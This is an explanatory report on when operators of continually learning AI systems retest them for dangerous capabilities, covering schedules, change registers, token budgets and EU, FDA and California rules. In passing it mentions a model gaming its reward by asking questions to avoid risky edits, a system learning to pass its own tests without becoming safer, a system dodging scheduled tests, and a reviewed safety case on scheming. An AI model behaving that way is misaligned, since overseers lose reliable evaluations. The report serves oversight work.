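# Triggers for retesting deployed AI systems that keep learning

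## How deployed AI systems keep learning and why test results expire

A retesting trigger is a rule, set in advance, that the operator of an AI system will test it again for dangerous abilities if a certain event happens or a measurement passes a certain value. Operators need such rules because some AI systems keep changing after release. Engineers may adjust the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. The system may also save notes and procedures from its work and reuse them, or someone may replace one of its tools. Companies test for dangerous abilities mostly before release, and the tests cost too much to repeat after every such change, so operators need a cheaper way to tell when an old result may no longer hold.

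### What the tests measure

Testers look for abilities that could help someone do great harm, for example in biology, cyberattacks or autonomous AI research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a biology test in which experts give the model increasingly sophisticated requests, measure how much dangerous information it returns, and write a report. The company can then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of a hazardous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In this report, "the full assessment" means the whole set of such tests, which is expensive to run.

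A test result applies only to the model that was tested. In the Oxford account, a government institute tests model M and reports on it, and the company then releases M. This reasoning works because the tested and released models are the same. If the released model learns, users get M′, then M″, and the report describes a model that nobody uses any more.

Whether a system is still the one that was tested depends on more than the model's weights. What an agent can do also depends on its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and control flow. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that improve with experience, therefore tests the whole system, with any combination of model and learning mechanism. Developers do not always make clear which components they are assessing. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability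 Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They could not tell whether "the model" in that argument meant the language model alone or also included scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. Until a developer specifies which components a result covers, nobody can tell which later changes invalidate it.

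A test result is also limited even on the day of the test. It depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out abilities that a model has but does not show by default. A model that fails a task might have passed with a better prompt. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Changes after release add to this uncertainty.

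### Three levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort learning after release by where the system keeps what it has learned.

In-context learning happens within one session, as in an ordinary chat over several turns. The system uses what the user has typed and what its tools have returned until the session ends, then starts the next session without that information.

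In storage-based learning, the model's weights stay fixed, but the system writes text or data to an external memory store and reads from it in later sessions. The store may hold facts about a user, documents, or reusable procedures written as instructions or code. A store of such procedures is called a skill library.

Parameter-based learning changes a model's weights in response to experience, and the change carries over into every later session. A single product can combine all three levels.

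Changes to stored text are easier to undo than changes to the weights. If a stored document turns out to be harmful, the operator can delete it. No one has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, a task the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares to brain surgery. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) distinguishes updates that are bounded and legible from updates that are neither. Bounded updates can move a system only so far from the version that was tested. Legible updates, such as a text file of notes, leave a record that a person can read. Both properties are matters of degree, but changes to stored text tend to be more bounded and legible than changes to the weights.

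As of May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe in-context learning and memory features as "already in wide use" and weight changes after release as still under research. Other accounts from the year agree about the leading general-purpose models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze the weights at release. If every piece of user feedback changed the model, the article says, bad actors could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its training. Lawfare reported that computer scientists had not yet made such learning robust enough to build into large language models. In June, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) still described learning from accumulated experience while keeping earlier abilities as an ideal for deployed agents.

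At least one narrower product is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, from live use. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions. Cursor turns the users' reactions into reward signals, computes new weights and runs its own tests on the new version. If the results are good, it releases that version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. For its earlier Tab model, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

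The gains from Composer's updates were modest. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the check before each release tests whether the model has got worse, so a version that had become much better at finding security holes would pass.

Experts disagree widely about when general-purpose models will learn through their weights at scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought in January 2026 that this was "pretty far by AI timelines". Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, agrees that no frontier model can do it yet, but sees recent research as a sign that it may be closer than people assume. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that fixing agents' remaining weaknesses, including their inability to learn this way, would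 take about a decade. In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution within the next year.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, doubts that continual learning will happen in the weights. Developers release a better model every few months, so learning in the weights would have to start over each time, or the user would stay a model behind. He expects systems to learn mostly through saved skills and context instead. This view has the most immediate bearing on retesting because memory stores and skill libraries are already in use, so operators' test results can already expire.

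### How a result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests before release. It refuses to write malware and explains why, gives limited help with exploiting known security holes and includes warnings, and follows standard guidelines for writing secure code.

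Over the next six months, the system works with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it learns how to exploit those vulnerabilities. Other users, usually with a legitimate purpose, push back when it refuses a request, and a learning process that rewards it for satisfying users gradually makes it refuse less. The test results are now out of date, although nobody attacked the system or set out to change it in this way.

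CodeBot gains a capability (something it can do) from the security researchers, while its readiness to refuse is a propensity (something it tends to do). The malware test confused the two, because the testers wanted to know whether CodeBot could write malware but learned only that it refuses. If it could write malware all along, weaker refusals would let users get more of it without any gain in capability. An operator can detect weaker refusals by counting refusals and fix them by repairing the safeguards, but a gain in capability calls for a new full assessment.

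CodeBot is a thought experiment, but ordinary training has changed the propensities of real systems. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Nothing suggests that Composer had become less able to edit. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describes a more worrying case. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, can weaken the model's safety training even when the dataset is harmless and commonly used.

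Pacchiardi and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as two parts of one behavioural profile, which changes as the system gains experience. A system may get better in one field at the expense of others, or lose abilities after a great many sessions. Practice at one task may also improve performance at another that seems unrelated, which they call cross-domain transfer. This complicates the design of triggers, because an operator who watches only for conversations about malware or pathogens would miss improvements in those areas that came from practice at something else.

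Some of the change is deliberate. Barrett and colleagues observe that several of the abilities behind stealth and deception, such as planning, creativity and a sense of what other people believe, also make a product more useful. The developer therefore works to increase these abilities between safety assessments, even though the last assessment relied on the system lacking them.

### Triggers and their errors

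Chan notes that current assessment methods are too expensive to run continually, which makes it impractical to reassess a system fully after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user multiplies the number of versions to test. Testing in advance with an artificial memory store helps only to a limited extent. Testers could perhaps make one as large as a real store, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that it would be much harder to reproduce months of work in which one event led to another.

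Frequent testing can also make test results less reliable. Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both warn that a system that keeps learning during deployment may also learn from its tests, and start passing them without becoming safer.

The operator therefore relies on a trigger, an easily checked signal that prompts the more demanding full assessment. The operator stores the last fully assessed version of the system, called the reference state, and watches for signs that the live system has moved away from it. The signal might be the date, the number of saved skills, or the score on a probe, which is a small set of test items that the operator runs often as a stand-in for the full assessment. When the signal meets the rule for retesting, the operator runs the full assessment to determine whether the system has become dangerous.

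A trigger can raise a false alarm, firing when no relevant capability has risen and wasting an assessment. It can also miss a crossing, the moment when a deployed system first exceeds a capability threshold, whether or not anyone notices. The system then stays in use without the safeguards its abilities call for. An alarm may also come late, and the time between the crossing and the alarm or test that reveals it is the detection delay. An operator can usually miss fewer crossings and shorten the delay by making the trigger more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms.

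Operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. They maintain the safety case for as long as the system runs. In their review of DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues asked AI developers to do the same. They said developers should name in advance the conditions that reopen the case, including model updates, jumps in capability found by continuous testing, changes in the scope of deployment and new intelligence about threats. Developers should also state when the case ceases to hold. DeepMind had extended its argument to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers found this boundary informal and not tied to anything measurable.

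Their list covers the right kinds of event, but these are not yet working triggers. If every model update required reassessment, a product on Cursor's five-hour cycle could need almost five reassessments a day. Someone has to decide which updates require reassessment, and on what evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which also calls for triggers, says none exist in mature form.

Any candidate signal therefore has to face three questions:

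- **Does it move when capability rises?** A signal that tracks something else, such as how often the system refuses, can stay flat through a crossing.
- **Does it stay still otherwise?** *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a changed memory store, or a higher score on a single task, can come about without any lasting change in what the agent does later. A trigger that fires on either will raise false alarms.
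- **Does it move early enough?** The full assessment itself takes time, so an alarm at the moment of crossing already leaves a gap. Forecasting would be better still, though Pacchiardi and colleagues, who propose it, warn that it may fail for some systems.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a coding and IT agent for its customers. Each week, the company updates the agent's weights and runs a 50-item probe, and the agent adds about 20 skills to its library. A full assessment costs $200,000. All these figures are invented.

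A full assessment after every weight update would cost this company $10.4 million a year, and one after every new skill about $208 million. If the agent crosses a threshold for cyberattack ability in week 30 and the probe raises the alarm in week 36, the detection delay is six weeks, during which the company releases six more updates and the agent saves about 120 more skills. A rule based on the number of skills would catch the crossing promptly only by luck, because the count rises by about 20 every week, including week 30.

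Suppose instead that an alarm had come in week 12, after the agent saved a batch of procedures for resetting passwords. The company would have spent $200,000 to learn that nothing relevant had changed. One such false alarm a month would cost $2.4 million a year, and a company paying that much will be tempted to switch the alarm off.

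## Testing on a fixed schedule

The simplest trigger is a fixed date, with the operator running the full assessment every three or six months, for example, whatever has happened to the system since the last one. This limits how old a test result can get, but not how much the system can change between tests. If the system crosses a threshold a week after one test, the change could go unnoticed until the next.

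### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

If tests are a time T apart and a crossing is equally likely at any moment between them, the next test comes T/2 after the crossing on average and T after it at most. An operator who tests every six months therefore leaves a crossing undetected for three months on average and six at worst.

The test itself takes time too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring one model on a set of mostly software tasks typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a full assessment took only two weeks, a 26-week schedule would give an average delay of 15 weeks and a worst case of 28.

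These calculations assume that the test detects the crossing. If each test instead detects it with probability p, independently of earlier tests, the average delay, excluding testing time, is T/2 + T(1 − p)/p. To take invented probabilities as an example, rushed tests every three months that catch half of all crossings would give an average delay of 4.5 months, while careful tests every six months that catch nine in ten would shorten it to about 3.7 months. The formula is optimistic because testers who reuse a weak prompt will probably miss the same ability again.

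A crossing can also be more likely at some points in the interval than at others. A system that was just below the threshold at its last test needs little further learning to cross it, so the crossing tends to come early in the interval and the average delay before the next test rises from T/2 towards T.

For the invented company with the coding and IT agent, a full assessment every 26 weeks would cost $400,000 a year. It would catch the week-30 crossing in week 52, which is 22 weeks late. Testing every 13 weeks would cost $800,000 a year and catch the crossing in week 39. Halving the interval halves the average delay but doubles the annual cost. The best interval depends on how much a late discovery costs, which is covered later in the discussion of sensitivity.

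### How far ability can grow between tests

The delay matters more if the system is improving quickly. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between tests that are T months apart.

The best-known doubling time is for METR's "time horizon", the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. In its January 2026 revision of the method, METR (2026) reported that its original data showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is a little over four months. The last column below shows what would happen if that figure halved.

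| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 8× | 64× |

All of these doubling times describe successive public model releases, which usually differ in training. METR does not follow a single deployed system as it learns. The 2.8× in the table is therefore a fair guide for an operator who replaces the model behind a product with the newest one every few months. For an agent that improves by saving skills, or by small weight updates like Cursor's, d could be much longer or, in a narrow field, much shorter, and an operator can't tell which from METR's figure.

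Even for model releases, the doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the 2.8× between about 2.6× and 3.2×. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a bias that could change the doubling time as well.

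It is also unclear how much added capability a doubling of the time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An operator cannot treat "2.8×" as a fixed step towards a threshold for cyberattack ability, let alone one for biology, which METR's tasks do not cover.

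The measure is also nearing its upper limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's schedule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its rules for when to test its models since September 2023 and has explained some of its changes to them. The first version of its policy called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency). The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which training compute does not reflect.

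In October 2024 Anthropic changed the rule to require retesting after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month rule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

The company's own record supports this. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said that the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. But such lapses lower p in the formula above, and testing more often does not make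 up for that if the shorter interval caused the rush.

The old rule had also been ambiguous about how to measure the interval, and an operator who writes a calendar trigger has to choose between two ways. If the interval runs from the end of one round of tests to the end of the next, testers have to guess how long the work will take and start early enough to finish on time. If it runs from start to start, they can take the time they need, but the result may arrive well after the date in the rule.

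Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and some models in internal use. Between reports, Anthropic also publishes an analysis of an individual model in two cases:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
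- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks of serious misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed.

The July text was still current in November, when *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) called it the latest version.

Version 3.4 sets a deadline for publishing reports but not for running tests. Each report has to give test results for every model it covers, but Anthropic could meet the deadline with results from the day a model was released. Reusing those results is reasonable if the system has not changed, but if it has kept learning, the report could describe an earlier version.

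Since July, Anthropic's reports can also describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add last-minute developments. With six months between reports, the latest published information could be about seven months old by the time the next report appears.

The off-cycle analyses only partly fill this gap. Both depend on Anthropic first judging that a model is much more capable or much riskier, but a retesting trigger is supposed to prompt that judgement. The first is also tied to the company deploying a model, so a system that became more capable through months of use, with no new release, might never set it off.

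### The EU Code of Practice and other developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, connects reporting to testing more closely. The Code is voluntary, and a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that could pose large-scale risks.

Measure 1.2 covers lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. Developers choose the "trigger points" for these tests and must describe and justify their choice. They can define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power spent on producing answers) or affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). If the lighter tests, incidents or monitoring after release give cause for concern, the developer widens the assessment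 or carries out a full one. This two-stage design resembles the probe and full assessment in the invented example, but the Code sets no number of months or amount of compute for the first stage.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. This does not apply if the model has not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one that has already been through the process.

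A developer also has to update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more inference compute, a new kind of use or a serious incident could provide such grounds. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the change. Under Measure 1.2, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment for both the six-month update and an update for a material change.

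The first exception needs the most scrutiny when a system keeps learning. A developer that updates the weights every five hours plainly cannot claim that the model is unchanged, but one whose agent has only added to its skill library might argue that it is, since the weights are the same.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved away from numerical triggers for testing. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, planned tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets no compute threshold and no schedule. It applies to new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what is possible, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning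 progress. By September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* called for an assessment at a model's first external release, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance.

These rules suit a company that ships distinct versions and can compare each with the one before, but they work less well when a system improves through hundreds of small steps, none of them material by itself. Testing on set dates would catch the combined effect of those steps, but neither company's framework sets any.

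### A threshold between two reports

Events at Anthropic in 2026 show what a regular report can miss. One of the company's thresholds, on AI research, counts as crossed if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the pace it would have without much help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

The August 2026 Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor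 of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, leaned towards thinking they had.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If it had already met the threshold by July 15, the detection delay was at least 118 days. By then the company had published a Risk Report on time, and the next was not due until February 2027. Zinner notes that Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had recognised a past significant acceleration only afterwards.

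The case is an ambiguous example of a missed crossing, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress across a whole company and experts still disagree about when Anthropic crossed it. The August report led people with good access to the evidence to consider the question, but they could not agree. A schedule ensures that someone checks, but checking helps only to the extent that the measurements are good enough to settle the question.

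Faster progress also makes a fixed schedule less effective. If the pace doubles, the doubling time d halves and the growth between two tests is squared, so 2.8× over six months becomes 8×. Anthropic uses the same arithmetic to illustrate its threshold, with a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute becoming 81-fold. To keep the growth between tests the same, an operator would have to halve the interval just as the tests were becoming harder to do well.

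### The case for and against a schedule

The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that the operator does not need to know what has changed. The test falls due whether the system has gained new weights, saved skills or better tools, or outsiders have found a prompt that brings out an ability it already had. Every other trigger depends on a particular signal and can miss changes that don't affect that signal. A system also cannot delay a scheduled test by behaving unremarkably, as it might with a trigger based on its own performance.

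A schedule is also easy to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because the rule contained a date, which a rule that calls for tests after a "material" change would lack. Under version 3.4, Anthropic hires an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and a missed publication date would be among the easiest failures to find. The quality of the work is much harder to check from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative.

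However, a fixed schedule wastes effort when the system has barely changed and is too slow when it is changing a lot. In six months, Cursor could go through about 880 of its five-hour update cycles. An assessment at the end of that period would cover only the latest version, so it would not show which update introduced a new ability or how long users had had it.

People can also plan around a known date. A product team that wants to avoid a delay could hold back a major upgrade until the day after an assessment, so that it runs as long as possible before the next one. An operator could prevent this by testing on a random day within each six-month period. If crossings remain equally likely at any time, the average time from a crossing to the next test rises only from T/2 to 7T/12, or from 3 months to 3.5. The worst case doubles to a year, because one test may fall at the start of its period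 and the next at the end of the following one. However, a major upgrade is usually deliberate and recorded, so an operator could also make the upgrade itself a trigger for retesting.

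## Changes to tools, scaffolding and settings

Operators know about deliberate changes to a deployed system in advance. A company that wants to give its agent a network scanner can run the full assessment with the scanner attached before any customer gets it. If the scanner takes the agent over a capability threshold, the company learns this before release, with zero detection delay, which scheduled retesting can't achieve. The release is delayed for as long as the assessment takes, which may be two weeks or more.

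### How a change register works

A change register is a log of every deliberate change to a system, with a rule for how much testing each kind of change requires. The log starts from a reference state, which the operator records at each full assessment. This state consists of the settings the testers used: the model version, the tools, the networks and accounts the system could reach, the scaffolding, the token budget for each task and the safeguards.

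*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a design for measuring what written skills add to an agent, shows how detailed such a record can be. It fixes the model version, the settings that control randomness, the limits on tokens, time and rounds of work, and the version of every tool. It also stores a hash of each input, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

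Each later change gets an entry listing the old value, the new value and the value covered by the last full assessment. The rule then assigns the change to a full assessment, a probe or no test, and the release software keeps the change switched off until any required testing is done. The type of change determines the response, so a product team under deadline can't skip a required test by arguing that its upgrade is immaterial.

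CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, offers a checklist of what to log. It sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it (tools, data sources, scaffolding and prompts), the safeguards, and the organisation, including who oversees the system. A table for hazardous capabilities might look like this:

| Change | Default response | Reason |
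|---|---|---|
| New base model, or a new version of the same one | Full assessment | Any ability may have changed |
| Tool, network or account that lets the agent act on outside systems | Full assessment in the fields the tool bears on | The agent can now carry out steps that it could only describe before |
| Token budget above the tested level | Probe at the new budget; full assessment once it reaches double the tested level | Scores can rise with each doubling |
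| New scaffolding | Probe; full assessment if the score rises | The effect varies between tasks |
| New group of users | Review of safeguards; probe if the users are specialists | The abilities are the same, but different people can draw on them |
| Smaller budget, withdrawn tool, new wording in the interface | Log entry only | There is little reason to expect a gain |

The second row saves money by testing only some fields. Similarly, CERRE notes that under EU product law, a maker who substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. Adding a connector to a chemistry database, for example, gives little reason to rerun the cyberattack tests. Testing only some fields is riskier for new weights, since gains in one field can carry over to another.

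The probe in the middle rows resembles the relative capability assessment described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers compare a new model with one already assessed, and if the new model does no better, they infer that it is no more dangerous. The Forum warns that two models can perform alike on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow field that matters for risk. A probe for a new security tool therefore needs test items on security.

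Some changes won't fit any row. For those, an operator could use a method that CERRE recommends from draft European guidance on software updates. The method is to check whether an update introduces new routes of attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk.

Suppose the invented company with the coding and IT agent logs 60 deliberate changes in a year, of which two need a full assessment, 15 need a probe and 43 need no test. The two assessments cost $400,000, the same as testing every 26 weeks. If adding a network scanner pushes the agent over the threshold in week 30, the company catches this before release, instead of 22 weeks late under the 26-week schedule. But if skills the agent has saved push it over, the register has no entry to trigger a test. The weekly weight updates also need a separate rule, since the first row of the table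 would require a full assessment for each one.

### How far settings alone can move a score

The clearest measurements are of the token budget's effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same models on cybersecurity tasks with different budgets. It measured time horizons much as METR does, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the leading models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

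Using the same suite and the smaller budget, AISI had estimated in February that the leading models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a rise from 2 hours to 14, or about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7), would take about 13 months of new model releases, but here it came from changing one setting. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the suite's longest task, which was 12 hours as of May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The other model's sixfold gain is within the range of task lengths.

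Larger budgets are also affordable. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that a run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. The model solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability, even though a customer could have used it to solve one for less than $60.

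Success rates in these tests grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds s points, then raising the budget from the tested B₀ to B₁ adds about s × log₂(B₁/B₀). If s were 3, for example, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million would add about 13 points. A register should therefore count budget increases in doublings above the tested level. An operator who tests at a very large budget can also raise the live budget to that level later without retesting.

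Larger token budgets do not help on every task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying out an exploit. A retesting trigger based on token budget is therefore well founded for cyberattack ability, but it could produce false alarms for biology, depending on how far the agent can test its own answers.

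The effect of scaffolding is harder to isolate. For its long runs in March, AISI gave the agents a tool that condenses their history to fit the limited text a model can take in at once. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from this design rather than the models, though newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffolding. The effects of scaffolding and budget also depend on each other. A large budget may do little for an agent that loses track of its work, so an operator who tested the two changes separately could miss their joint effect.

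Written skills offer a cleaner comparison. Dong and colleagues cite SkillsBench, an earlier study of 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffolding that varied only whether the agent had suitable skills. Skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points but lowered scores on 13 tasks. A person had picked the right skills for each task, so an agent that has to search a large library would probably gain less. The 13 lower scores also qualify the last row of the table, because withdrawing a skill or tool could occasionally improve performance.

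Developers can update a model without changing its name, so a register that records only names would not show the change. In May, AISI reported on a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it had already tested. The newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the earlier result was out of date.

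### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act already has rules for changes to AI systems. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Before release, these systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The assessment doesn't test for hazardous capabilities, but the law's approach to later changes can also be applied to tests that do.

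Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. CERRE explains this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's official reasoning, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

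Article 43(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires that documentation to describe the planned changes in detail, explain how the system will stay compliant and include signed and dated test reports. The documentation must also describe the relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life.

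Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this exception. In Article 43 they replaced only paragraph 3, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. They also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

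Which changes the exception covers depends on how the provider drafts the first assessment. CERRE gives the example of a retailer with a tool that ranks job applicants. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications or lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one that predicts much better or worse. Any of these changes could count as substantial or routine, depending on what the provider foresaw in the assessment. A provider can therefore avoid later work by including many possible changes in the first assessment. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body can object that the plan is too broad.

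### Change plans for medical devices

A maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each.

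The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission to the FDA. For example, a maker who wants to retrain a scan-reading program every quarter could submit a plan describing the new data it will use, the accuracy each version must reach on a fixed set of scans and the likely effect on patients. A change to what the program diagnoses would fall outside that plan.

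### Modified models in state law

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review.

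The California trigger is narrower than a change register. It leads only to a report, which a developer could publish without repeating every test, and it covers only changes to the model. A new tool or a twentyfold increase in the token budget doesn't change the model, so a developer could plausibly conclude that no report is due, even after a change that raised AISI's horizon from 2 hours to 14. An older California law is broader in this respect. It attaches duties to a substantial modification of a generative AI "system or service", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a summary of the bill and existing law.

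### Could a plan limit capability?

An operator could write a similar plan for hazardous capabilities. It would list the permitted changes, the probe each change must pass and the harm that could follow if the probe were wrong. As long as the system stayed within the plan, the last full assessment would remain valid.

The difficulty is that medical plans mostly set a minimum level of performance, while a safety plan has to set a maximum level of capability. If a scan-reading program must find at least 90% of tumours, a good result on a sound test set is direct evidence that it does. An AI operator has to show that an agent *cannot* do something, and if the agent fails in a test, that may only mean that the testers used a weak prompt or too few tokens. A general-purpose agent also has no single task to measure. It could become much better at breaking into networks while every figure in its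 technical documentation stayed within the planned range.

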